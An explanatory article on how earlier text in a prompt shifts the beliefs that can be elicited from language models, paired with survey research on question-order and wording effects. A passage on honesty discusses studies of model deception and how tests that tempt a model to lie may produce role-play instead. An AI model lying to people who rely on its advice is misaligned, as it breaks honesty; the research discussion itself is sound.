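# How preceding context shifts the beliefs that can be elicited from a language model

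## Beliefs, answers and context in a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model receives the user's question as text and produces the text that follows. Its answer depends on the question and on any text before it, such as earlier questions, worked examples, an article, a user's claims or a role for the model to play. People try to find out what a model believes by asking it, observing its choices or examining its internal workings. Researchers call these methods elicitation, and all of them have to account for the effect of the preceding text.

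The set of basic science questions written for *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The answer is no, because sound is a vibration of matter and a vacuum contains almost no matter. Suppose a researcher asks the same model this question four times. The first time, nothing comes before the question. The second time, the researcher first includes two other questions with wrong answers (yes, ice is denser than water, and yes, the Moon makes its own light). The third time, the researcher first gives the model a long article arguing that sound crosses empty space. The fourth time, the researcher first tells the model to play a starship captain in a film where explosions can be heard through space.

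The model may well answer no the first time and yes some or all of the other times. That change is easy to observe, but it is harder to find out what else differs. The model might now treat the false claim as true and rely on it in a calculation, or it might only be continuing a pattern of wrong answers or playing a character.

### How the context enters the computation

The context is all the text a model is given when it answers, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and documents. In a chat product, the user does not see all of it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the developer typically supplies an opening text describing the assistant's role, which the program places before the user's first message. So even the first of the four contexts, "nothing", may include hidden instructions.

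The program splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) for every possible next token. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

For a yes/no question, the probabilities hold more information than the printed answer. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.03 with an empty context, the program will print "Yes" about three times in a hundred, even though the model is the same in every run. If the article raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.30, most printed answers will still be "No", and a researcher who looks at only one will probably miss the tenfold increase.

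Two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations, produce these probabilities. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns any input into an output. Training adjusts them, first to make the model predict real text well and then to move it towards answers that people rate highly. After that they normally stay fixed, whatever users type. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular context to predict the next token. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

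Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that when Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has processed 100 tokens, each new prediction draws on 64,000 separate links to those earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers. None of the four contexts changes the model's weights. The article affects the model only through activations, so a new conversation starts from the same weights with no trace of the article.

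The two wrongly answered questions are in-context examples, meaning questions given with their answers before the question of interest. Models are very good at picking up a pattern from such examples and continuing it, and developers use this to show a model a task without retraining it. This ability also makes the second context hard to interpret, because answering wrongly is itself a pattern the model can continue.

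### Report, representation and disposition

When people say that a model believes something, they may mean any of three things. The first is its report, which is the answer it gives when asked, either as text or as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The second is a representation, a pattern of activations that carries information about the statement, such as whether it is true. Researchers look for such patterns by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as truth from the model's activations. The third is a disposition to act, reason and revise as if it held the belief. For example, if a model designing a warning system for astronauts outside a space station proposes a loudspeaker on the hull, it is acting as though sound crosses a vacuum, whatever it answers when asked directly.

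In people these three usually occur together, though not always, as when someone is acting or being polite. There is little reason to expect this in a model, because training rewards it for producing a suitable continuation. After the captain's instruction, that continuation is "yes", even if the activations still represent the claim as false.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed a model to play historical figures who held views that science has since rejected. The model took on the character in every identity check, but probes found little change in how it represented the truth of those views. A model's behavior can also be inconsistent across situations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model highly persuasive instructions that asserted false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead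 of the usual 350°F. The model generally used these facts in tasks where they mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless they were absurd. But it often gave them up when a second model argued against them.

A model's internal representations are no easier to interpret than its answers. In a warm-up exercise, Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on science questions with an empty context, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers as factual. The researchers suspected that it had picked up which answer was the right one to give, which matches the truth only when the model is supposed to be truthful. They did not conclude that the model's beliefs about physics had changed. A measurement from inside the model can therefore reflect what the model would say rather than what it believes.

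### Whether "belief" is the right word

Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, counts as belief. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This view, called interpretationism, does not require any particular pattern of activations. On this view, a model believes that sound crosses a vacuum if attributing that belief to it predicts its answers about the loudspeaker and the physics homework, and the bets it would take.

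Such a claim is attractive because a test could show it to be false. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models, one inferred number per case predicts responses to many differently framed prompts. The standard worry is that the view is too generous, because a thermometer's behaviour also fits a simple story about what it believes and wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one reply, which adds background conditions that a system must meet before good predictions count. Context effects raise a more pressing difficulty, because a model that answers no, yes, yes and yes to the same question is hard to predict with any single set of beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman accept this about the model as a whole, so their view works only if something smaller than the model holds the beliefs.

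Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside instead. Their reason is that the usual ways of getting honest beliefs out of people break down. Economists can pay a forecaster who announces probability x an amount of 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. A forecaster who really holds probability p then expects p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²), which is greatest when x = p, so honesty pays best. A model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care. What researchers do have is complete access to the numbers inside. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as belief-like, and they give four standards, each a matter of degree:

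- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation mostly matches the truth.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording. A model that marks "sound can travel through a vacuum" as false should mark "sound cannot travel through a vacuum" as true.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works for acoustics, geography and anything else.
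- Use: the model relies on it in producing output. If a researcher edits the activations so that the vacuum claim registers as true, the astronauts should get their loudspeaker.

Accuracy alone is a weak standard, because many other properties coincide with truth in a test set, such as being a sentence that most Westerners would accept. Herrmann and Levinstein think it possible that no representation in current models meets all four standards, in which case they think talk of belief would not help much. Part of their case is out of date, because they wrote in 2024 that models show too little behaviour to support inferences about belief, and researchers can now give models long tasks with tools and watch what they do. The case for also examining a model's internals does not depend on that premise.

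Their standards also don't cover the four contexts, because they apply to a model at one moment. The textbook rule for change over time is conditionalization: after learning E, a person's new probability for a claim should equal their old probability for that claim given E. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models may update temporarily on information in a prompt, and they leave open how stable a belief must be to count as one. Conditionalization also doesn't specify what E is. An article is a kind of evidence, and a good one may reasonably shift a reader's beliefs a little. Two wrong answers about ice and the Moon are evidence about what the questioner wants, but hardly any evidence about sound.

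Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down": it has no true voice behind its characters, and so no beliefs in a literal sense. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then has it reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. The example is good, but it concerns a fact that does not exist until the model writes it down. The fact that sound needs a medium, by contrast, appears in countless textbooks, and the weights may well encode it before anyone asks.

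Shanahan had also written that a bare model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because that helped them reproduce. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan makes a milder claim, denying any metaphysical pronouncement and saying the point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word is ordinarily used in situations such as someone checking whether a pot is full and then speaking and acting differently as a result, and it fits better as a system gains senses and ways of acting. Models that fetch web pages, run code and correct themselves using the results are somewhat closer to this ordinary case.

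Most experimenters use a less demanding notion of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests reveal, without claiming that the model literally holds beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such states "quasi-beliefs", a term that lets people study them without first settling whether they are real beliefs.

### Whose belief it would be

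In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that the holder of a belief is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself, in the sense of its weights, partly because the weights do not change during a conversation and partly because the same weights behave very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

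Beckmann and Butlin add personas to the list, meaning stable characters, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that a model can take on repeatedly. The main one is the helpful assistant that developers train into their products. Beckmann and Butlin do not settle on either personas or conversations. In favour of personas, they argue that behaviour is more consistent within one, and that researchers have found directions in the activations that switch a model from one character to another. Results on role-play are so far mixed on how much switching characters changes what a model represents as true.

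How to interpret the four answers about sound depends on what counts as the believer. If the weights hold the belief, the researcher has measured one believer four times, and any disagreement is measurement error or inconsistency in the believer. If each conversation is a believer, the researcher has measured four believers with different contexts, and they need not agree any more than four people would. If beliefs belong to personas, the researcher has probably questioned the assistant in the first three contexts, and has questioned a starship captain in the fourth.

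### Why it matters to people who question models

A researcher who gives a model a questionnaire about its values usually wants to learn about the model in general, across the thousands of other contexts in which people will use it. If the answers belong to one persona under one set of hidden instructions, they may not carry over to those contexts. Tests of knowledge have a similar weakness. A model that answers wrongly after reading a misleading article may still get the engineering right, and the cake experiment shows that a model can also get the engineering wrong by relying on a claim it will drop when pressed. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants, recommends whom to hire and explains why. An employer needs to know whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation, and cannot tell from the explanation alone.

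Honesty is the hardest case, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. The captain's "yes" is a line in a film, but the same word from a model advising an engineer might be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model believed, in whichever sense of belief matters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals do, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A tester who writes a scenario to tempt a model into lying may therefore get role-play instead, and the two can look identical in the model's output.

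## Survey experiments on question order and wording

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. A random half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes about Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question and 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

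In a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers randomly assign each respondent to one of two question orders. The two halves therefore hold much the same opinions before the interview starts, and a difference in their answers larger than sampling error can be attributed to the order. With about 500 people in each half, the difference must be roughly 6 percentage points or more. The design cannot show how the order affected any particular person, because nobody answers the same question for the first time in both orders.

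### Assimilation and contrast

In the Gallup poll, each man's rating moved towards the other's, which is called assimilation. The Pew Research Center found the same effect in a poll in November 2008, just after Barack Obama's election. When asked first about Republican leaders, 66% of respondents said they should work with Obama, but 81% said so after being asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Support for Democratic cooperation was 82% when that question came first and 71% when it came second.

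A contrast effect instead pushes the answers to two questions further apart. In a March 1995 Gallup poll about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, 48% of those who gave an opinion called Gingrich honest when asked about him first, and 41% did when asked about him after Dole. Dole was the more trusted of the two, and his rating rose slightly when he came second. Contrast can also affect only one of the two questions. In a 2003 Pew survey, support for legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples was 37% without a question about gay marriage just before it and 45% with one, while answers about gay marriage hardly depended on the order.

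Some question pairs fit neither label. In 1996, Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. Each estimate was higher when its question came second.

### The classic pairs

The best-known order effect dates from 1948, when 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send news home, but 73% said so if they had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018, *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*). The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness, since people who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to refuse it to the other.

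Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 book most later work builds on, repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Tom W. Smith, who helped run the General Social Survey of American attitudes, reanalysed their data. Support for letting communist reporters into the United States was about 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second, according to the counts in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*.

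Smith also split the answers about American reporters by what people had said about communist ones. Among people who would admit communist reporters, nearly everyone approved of American reporters in Russia, whatever the order. Among those who would keep communist reporters out, 40% approved of American reporters when that question came first, but only 22% did when it came second. The comparison is imperfect because the order also changes how many people end up in the refusing group. Still, in eight of the ten question pairs that Smith examined, the order effect depended on how people had answered the first question, and was either confined to those who gave a particular answer or larger among them.

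A 1947 Gallup experiment asked Americans whether labour unions and businesses should each be allowed to spend money to help elect candidates, and varied which question came first. Support for union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it came second. Support for business spending was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it came second.

Schuman and Presser found a different effect with a pair of abortion questions. One asks whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and the other asks the same about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, 61% said yes to the question about the married woman when it came first, and 48% did when it came second. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was 83% or 84% in either order. The answers were therefore further apart when the defect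 question came first, whereas even-handedness would have pulled them together. Smith found a drop of about 13 points both among people who approved of abortion for a defect and among people who opposed it. This was one of only two pairs in which the order effect didn't depend on the answer to the question asked first.

### Wording and the order of the options

A small change in a question's wording can affect answers as much as the question before it. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) describes a telephone survey from December 1983 that asked half the sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Although not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, 37% of those asked the first version would not allow the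 speeches, while only 19% of those asked the second would forbid them. Either version alone would have given a confident estimate of how many Americans wanted such speeches stopped, but the two estimates would have been quite different.

The same research programme varied the order of the answer options. Interviewers said that some people think the country's oil will be used up in about 15 years and others think there will still be plenty in 25, then asked which view was closer to being right. The share of respondents who chose "used up" was 15% when that option came first and 28% when it came last.

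The size of the effect in that experiment is not typical. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, each with two options read in both orders. On average, an option gained 2.2 points from being read last. This gain was statistically significant in 19% of the experiments, while 79% showed no significant effect in either direction. The first option had a significant advantage in fewer than 2%, which is no more than chance would produce. Long or difficult questions and questions asked late in the interview were more prone to the effect.

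### The replication in twelve countries

Nearly all of this evidence came from Americans answering in English. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues reran two of the classic question pairs on probability samples from the United States and eleven other countries, with 25,640 people in all.

For the question about unions and businesses, the researchers predicted that order would matter only where people already favoured one side, since even-handedness could not otherwise change their answers. People favoured one side in seven of the eleven samples that received this pair. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, they were more willing to let unions spend money, and support for businesses rose by 4 to 6 points when the union question came first. The matching fall in support for unions was significant only in the United States and Canada. Danes and Taiwanese favoured businesses,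 and asking about businesses first raised their support for unions by about 5 points. Icelanders also favoured businesses, but the order raised their support for businesses and left their support for unions unchanged. In the four samples where people favoured neither side (two from Germany, one each from Norway and Sweden), the order made no difference. The results mostly fit the prediction, but the effects were about half the size of the 10-point shift for businesses in 1947.

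The abortion effect was larger and more widespread. The table shows the percentage of respondents who would permit an abortion for a married woman who wants no more children.

| Sample | Question asked first | Asked after the defect question | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GESIS Panel) | 77.7 | 56.9 | −20.8 |
| Germany (Internet Panel) | 80.2 | 59.6 | −20.6 |
| Portugal | 66.4 | 52.0 | −14.4 |
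| United Kingdom | 76.8 | 64.1 | −12.7 |
| Netherlands | 72.7 | 60.8 | −11.9 |
| Taiwan | 77.3 | 66.3 | −11.0 |
| Norway | 85.9 | 75.2 | −10.7 |
| Iceland | 86.2 | 75.8 | −10.4 |
| United States (Gallup) | 65.0 | 54.8 | −10.2 |
| Denmark | 91.5 | 81.6 | −9.9 |
| Canada | 80.1 | 72.1 | −8.0 |
| United States (TESS) | 56.3 | 50.8 | −5.5 |
| Sweden | 93.4 | 90.0 | −3.4 |
| Japan | 41.2 | 42.9 | +1.7 |

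The change in Japan is well within sampling error, and the one in the smaller American sample falls just short of significance. The Scandinavian results cast doubt on the leading explanations of the effect, though not on the effect itself. Those explanations assume that people see a defect as a much better reason for an abortion than not wanting another child. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes rated the two reasons about equally when each question came first, but the effect still appeared.

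Question order changed the percentages but hardly changed the ranking of countries. For each of the four questions, the correlation across countries between answers when it was asked first and answers when it was asked second was at least 0.91. A comparison of Portugal with Canada would therefore give nearly the same result with either order, provided that both countries got the same one. But the estimated share of Germans who support legal abortion in this case would be 80% or 60%, depending on the order.

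### How often the order makes no difference

Researchers chose the classic question pairs because they expected them to show order effects, so the pairs are a poor guide to how common such effects are. Schuman and Presser looked instead for unplanned effects in a 1971 Detroit survey, where earlier experiments had happened to change the context of 113 later questions. Eight of those questions showed a significant difference, about two more than chance would give, and after inspecting them Schuman and Presser judged three of the differences to be real.

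Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, searched a much larger set of questions. The 1988 and 1989 surveys used several versions of the questionnaire, and most questions followed different material in different versions. After adjustment for the sample design, answers to between 3% and 4% of those questions differed significantly between versions, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Smith then checked each case against other years, looked for a plausible trigger, and judged 11 or 12 effects to be real. From the Detroit search and the 1988 data, Smith estimated that unplanned effects occur in about one in every 40 to 60 questions. Smith thought this estimate was probably too low, because surveys keep closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other.

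Question order often has no effect even when the questions are related. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, in both orders, and found no effect on the answers. The pair looks like a good candidate for an even-handedness effect, and it would have been hard to say beforehand why order should not matter here when it moved the German abortion answers by 20 points.

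### Whether strong opinions resist

Pollsters long assumed that context sways only people with weak opinions. Krosnick and Schuman tested this in 27 national survey experiments, run between 1974 and 1984, that varied question order, option order or wording. After the main question, interviewers asked how certain people were, how strongly they felt, or how much the issue mattered to them when voting. Some experiments used two of these measures, giving 31 tests in total. People with weaker opinions showed the larger effect in 15 tests and the smaller effect in the other 16, about what chance would produce.

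The first abortion experiment, in August 1979, suggested that question order affects less certain people more. The order changed the answers of very certain people by 10 points and those of people who found the issue difficult by 28. Three repeats found no significant difference between the groups. The shifts were 15 points for the certain group and 18 for the other, then 8 and 12, then 25 and 22. The choice between "forbid" and "allow" moved certain people by 17 points and uncertain people by 19.

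On the oil question, reversing the order of the options raised the odds of choosing "used up" (the share choosing it divided by the share choosing "plenty") 2.4-fold among people who were certain of their view and 2.2-fold among those who were uncertain. Raw percentages can make the certain group look more resistant, because its share choosing "used up" rose by only 9 points, compared with 18 in the uncertain group. Very few certain people thought the oil would run out, so their percentage started near zero, and a similar change in odds moved it by fewer points.

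When a question offered a middle option, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same", people with weak feelings chose it far more readily than people with strong ones. This was the only kind of change that worked as the pollsters had assumed. Other changes affected people who said they were certain almost as much as people who did not. This evidence is limited because it depends on how certain people say they are, usually in answer to a single follow-up question, and a better measure might separate the two groups more clearly.

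### The QQ equality

Although order effects vary widely in size and direction, Wang and Busemeyer proposed a precise rule for them, called the "quantum question" or QQ equality. Under this rule, the share of people who answer yes to one of two questions and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first.

The table below illustrates this with the Clinton and Gore poll. It leaves out people who did not answer yes or no, so its totals differ slightly from the published percentages.

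| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 |

The share of people giving different answers about the two men is 0.221 when Clinton comes first (0.045 + 0.177, summed before rounding) and 0.225 when Gore comes first (0.026 + 0.199). More people say yes to both men when Gore comes first, so the order clearly affects the answers. But the share saying no to both falls by almost exactly as much, so the share giving different answers barely changes.

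Probability theory does not require this equality. The two columns describe different people who had different interviews, and each column only has to add up to 1. If everyone in the Gore-first half had repeated their first answer, while the Clinton-first half answered as in the table, the shares giving different answers would be 0 and 0.221, which breaks no law of probability. The equality would hold automatically if people had fixed answers to both questions, but then there would be no order effects. It is interesting because it can hold even when question order changes individual answers.

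Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that borrows the mathematics of measurement in quantum physics. The model represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction, and giving the answer turns the arrow to point that way. In the simplest version, with two dimensions, let θ be the angle between "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore". The chance that the second answer differs from the first is then sin²θ, whichever question came first and whatever the first answer was, so the share of people giving different answers must be the same in both orders. Fitting the real poll takes more dimensions, since 8% of those who said yes to Clinton switched to no for Gore, while 38% of those who said no switched to yes, but the equality holds in any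 number of dimensions.

The main test was *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), in which Wang, Solloway and colleagues examined 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments and found that the equality held closely. Costello and Watts reprint the details in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. Of the surveys, 66 came from Pew and included every one from the previous decade that had varied the order of two questions. Together they showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004) and no significant departure from the equality (p = 0.46). *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) reanalyzed 73 question pairs, singled out six to check, and found that one departed significantly (p = 0.008), which is unremarkable among 73 pairs.

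The 72 datasets are good evidence for the equality, but only 17 of them test it properly. When question order barely changes the answers, the share of respondents who answer the two questions differently cannot change much either, so the equality is bound to hold approximately. The 17 datasets had order effects above 0.10 on the measure used by Wang and colleagues, and their departures from the equality were still small.

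Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other will be the same in either order, but this did not hold in a 1999 Gallup poll. The poll asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share who gave different answers for the two players was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model predicts this exception, because its derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the context, and the interviewers also read out background on each player before asking about him. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the poll results had been published.

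The abortion pair has no such explanation. Smith's counts for the 1979 experiment imply that 38% gave different answers to the two questions when the defect question came first and 29% when it came second. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. The German Internet Panel found a difference in the same direction. When the defect question came first, 91.5% approved of abortion for a defect and 59.6% approved for a woman who wanted no more children, so at least 31.9% must have given different answers. In the reverse order, 80.2% approved for the woman who wanted no more children and 91.8% for a defect, so at most 28% can have given different answers. The equality therefore describes many question pairs well, but it does not hold for every pair with a strong order effect.

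Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a much simpler process than a quantum one also satisfies the equality, so passing the test does not show that people's beliefs behave like quantum states. Let a and b be the shares saying yes to questions A and B when each comes first. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. The share giving different answers is then (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b], which is the same in either order. There is still an order effect, because support for B changes by r(a − b) when it comes second. If people answered this way, order effects would grow in proportion to the gap between a and b, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in their surveys (a correlation of 0.04). Costello and Watts offer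 another account without quantum mathematics, in which people estimate probabilities from noisy memories and the first question primes the second.

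## Where context acts when people answer survey questions

Until the 1980s, survey researchers mostly assumed that people answer a question by looking inward for their opinion and reporting it. On this theory, an answer could be wrong only if the person lied, usually to make a good impression. Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, explain that order effects showed the theory's limits. For example, people answer differently about other abortions when they are first asked about abortion in cases of birth defects, and lying does not easily explain the change.

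Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages. A person works out what the question means, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgement, and chooses an answer to report. Fritz Strack and Leonard Martin proposed a similar account in 1987.

An earlier question can affect any stage of answering, and what the changed answer means depends on the stage. If the question affects understanding, the person has judged a different issue from the one the researcher meant. If it affects what they retrieve or how they weigh it, their judgement itself has changed, at least for the moment. The person says something other than what they think only if the question affects reporting.

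### Understanding the question

People sometimes have to guess what a question is about. In a 1986 study, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured it, compared with 12.5% after unrelated questions and 8.8% when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. Apparently, the block led people to think the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the study was repeated with another unfamiliar issue, the block of earlier questions had no effect if the question itself explained the issue. This suggests that the block had worked by changing what people thought the question meant.

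It can be unclear what even a familiar question covers. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. People who had just rated their relationship apparently had it in mind and gave it more weight when they rated their life. But when the researchers said beforehand that they would ask about both, the correlation was only 0.18, even though the relationship question still came first.

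The announcement is very unlikely to have made people forget their relationship. Schwarz and colleagues favour an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in a conversation try to be informative and avoid repeating what the other person already knows. In Strack and Schwarz's example, "New York" is a good answer to "Where do you live?" when a colleague from abroad asks, but a useless one when the question comes from a colleague at a New York university. Likewise, someone who has just described their marriage and sees the two questions as a pair may take the second to be asking about the rest of their life.

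Under this reading, the earlier question produces contrast instead of assimilation. Suppose a man would give his marriage 2 out of 10 and his work and health 8 each, and rates his life by averaging whatever he considers. He rates his life at 6 if his marriage is on his mind, but at 8 if he leaves it out because he has already covered it. A happily married man would rate his life lower if he left out his marriage. This would explain why, in a survey described by Norman Bradburn, fewer people called themselves "very happy" after a question about their marriage. In another experiment, people judged driving standards in general less harshly after they had rated young drivers, as if they had left young drivers out.

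A longer list of specific questions seems to remove the ambiguity. When Schwarz and colleagues asked about work and leisure as well as the relationship, the correlation was 0.46 without the announcement and 0.48 with it. After several questions about parts of life, a question about life as a whole sounds like a request to sum up.

However, the marriage study has replicated poorly. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the two basic orders with 7,460 people and found correlations of 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with the life question first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. Earlier tasks in the session might have weakened the effect, but the correlation was 0.41 in both orders among the 470 people who began with these questions. The original comparison used 100 people. *Many Labs 2* did not retest the announcement, so the contrast effect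 has not been tested in a large sample. People may well leave out what they have already said, but the original correlations are weak evidence that they do.

### Retrieving considerations

People rarely recall everything they believe about an issue before they answer. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration". For example, someone asked about defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon. Zaller and Feldman assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, that they answer by averaging the ones that come to mind, and that recently used ones are more likely to come to mind. This account is known as belief sampling.

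Suppose a person holds six considerations for a proposal and four against, and samples four of the ten. On average, 60% of the sample will be in favour. Now suppose an earlier question guarantees that the sample includes two of the considerations against. The other two come from the remaining eight, six of which are in favour, so they contribute 2 × 6/8 = 1.5 considerations in favour on average. The expected share in favour therefore falls to 1.5/4, or 37.5%, even though the considerations stored in the person's memory haven't changed.

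The effect on a yes/no answer can be larger. If the person says yes when most of the sample is in favour and tosses a coin when it is evenly split, the chance of a yes falls from 67% to 27%. Across many such people, a survey would show a 40-point order effect. Thinking longer should help, because if a person samples eight of the ten considerations, the expected share in favour falls only from 60% to 56%. Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that this may not always work, since the first beliefs people recall can steer them towards other beliefs that agree with the first.

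Tourangeau and Rasinski tested the retrieval stage with a question about legal abortion. People who had first answered four questions about women's rights were more supportive than people who had answered four about traditional values, and those who got neutral questions fell in between. Abortion is a familiar issue and the question was simple, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the difference. They also pointed out that the effect was clearest when the earlier questions were scattered, whereas the inflation questions had affected answers only when asked as a block.

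That last clue, the position of the earlier questions, does not reliably show which stage they affect. For *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, Tourangeau and colleagues interviewed people twice by telephone and varied the preceding questions in the second interview. For instance, some people answered questions about the Vietnam War before one about American policy in Nicaragua, while others answered questions about Cuba first. The preceding questions changed the answers on three of the four issues in the survey. But this time the effect was strongest when those questions came in a block just before the main one.

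Belief sampling also predicts who will be affected by an earlier question. If all ten of a person's considerations point the same way, the question has no opposing ones to bring to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Tourangeau and colleagues that found order effects only among people who reported mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. The effects averaged 19 points and ranged from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending.

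This can be reconciled with Krosnick and Schuman's finding that people who are certain of their view are about as susceptible as everyone else, because people can feel certain without having considered both sides. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who insisted in May 1987 that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. In general, whether a person's answer changed was related to conflict between their comments across the two interviews, but hardly at all to conflict within the first interview.

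Zaller and Feldman (1987) asked people what came to mind, either just before or just after they answered a survey question. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* reported that about two-thirds of those who described their thoughts beforehand gave reasons on both sides over two interviews.

People can also discard what comes to mind. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people's mood, which depends partly on the weather, affected how satisfied they said they were with their lives. The effect disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then recognised their mood as a poor guide to their lives. Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that obvious context may influence answers less than subtle context does, or even push them in the opposite direction.

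### Forming the judgement

A judgement also needs a standard of comparison. In 1985, Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger had people recall good or bad events and then rate their current satisfaction with life. Those who recalled good events rated themselves less happy than those who recalled bad ones. People had apparently compared their present lives with the memories, since good memories should have raised the rating if people had simply added them to their other considerations. When people recalled the events vividly and in detail, the effect reversed, probably because the memories changed their mood. The experiment separates judgement from retrieval, but after what happened to the marriage study, it needs a large replication too.

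Tourangeau and Rasinski place the norm of even-handedness at this stage too, because it gives people a different rule for judging whether to admit communist reporters. But people have to recall the rule before they can apply it, so retrieval also plays a part.

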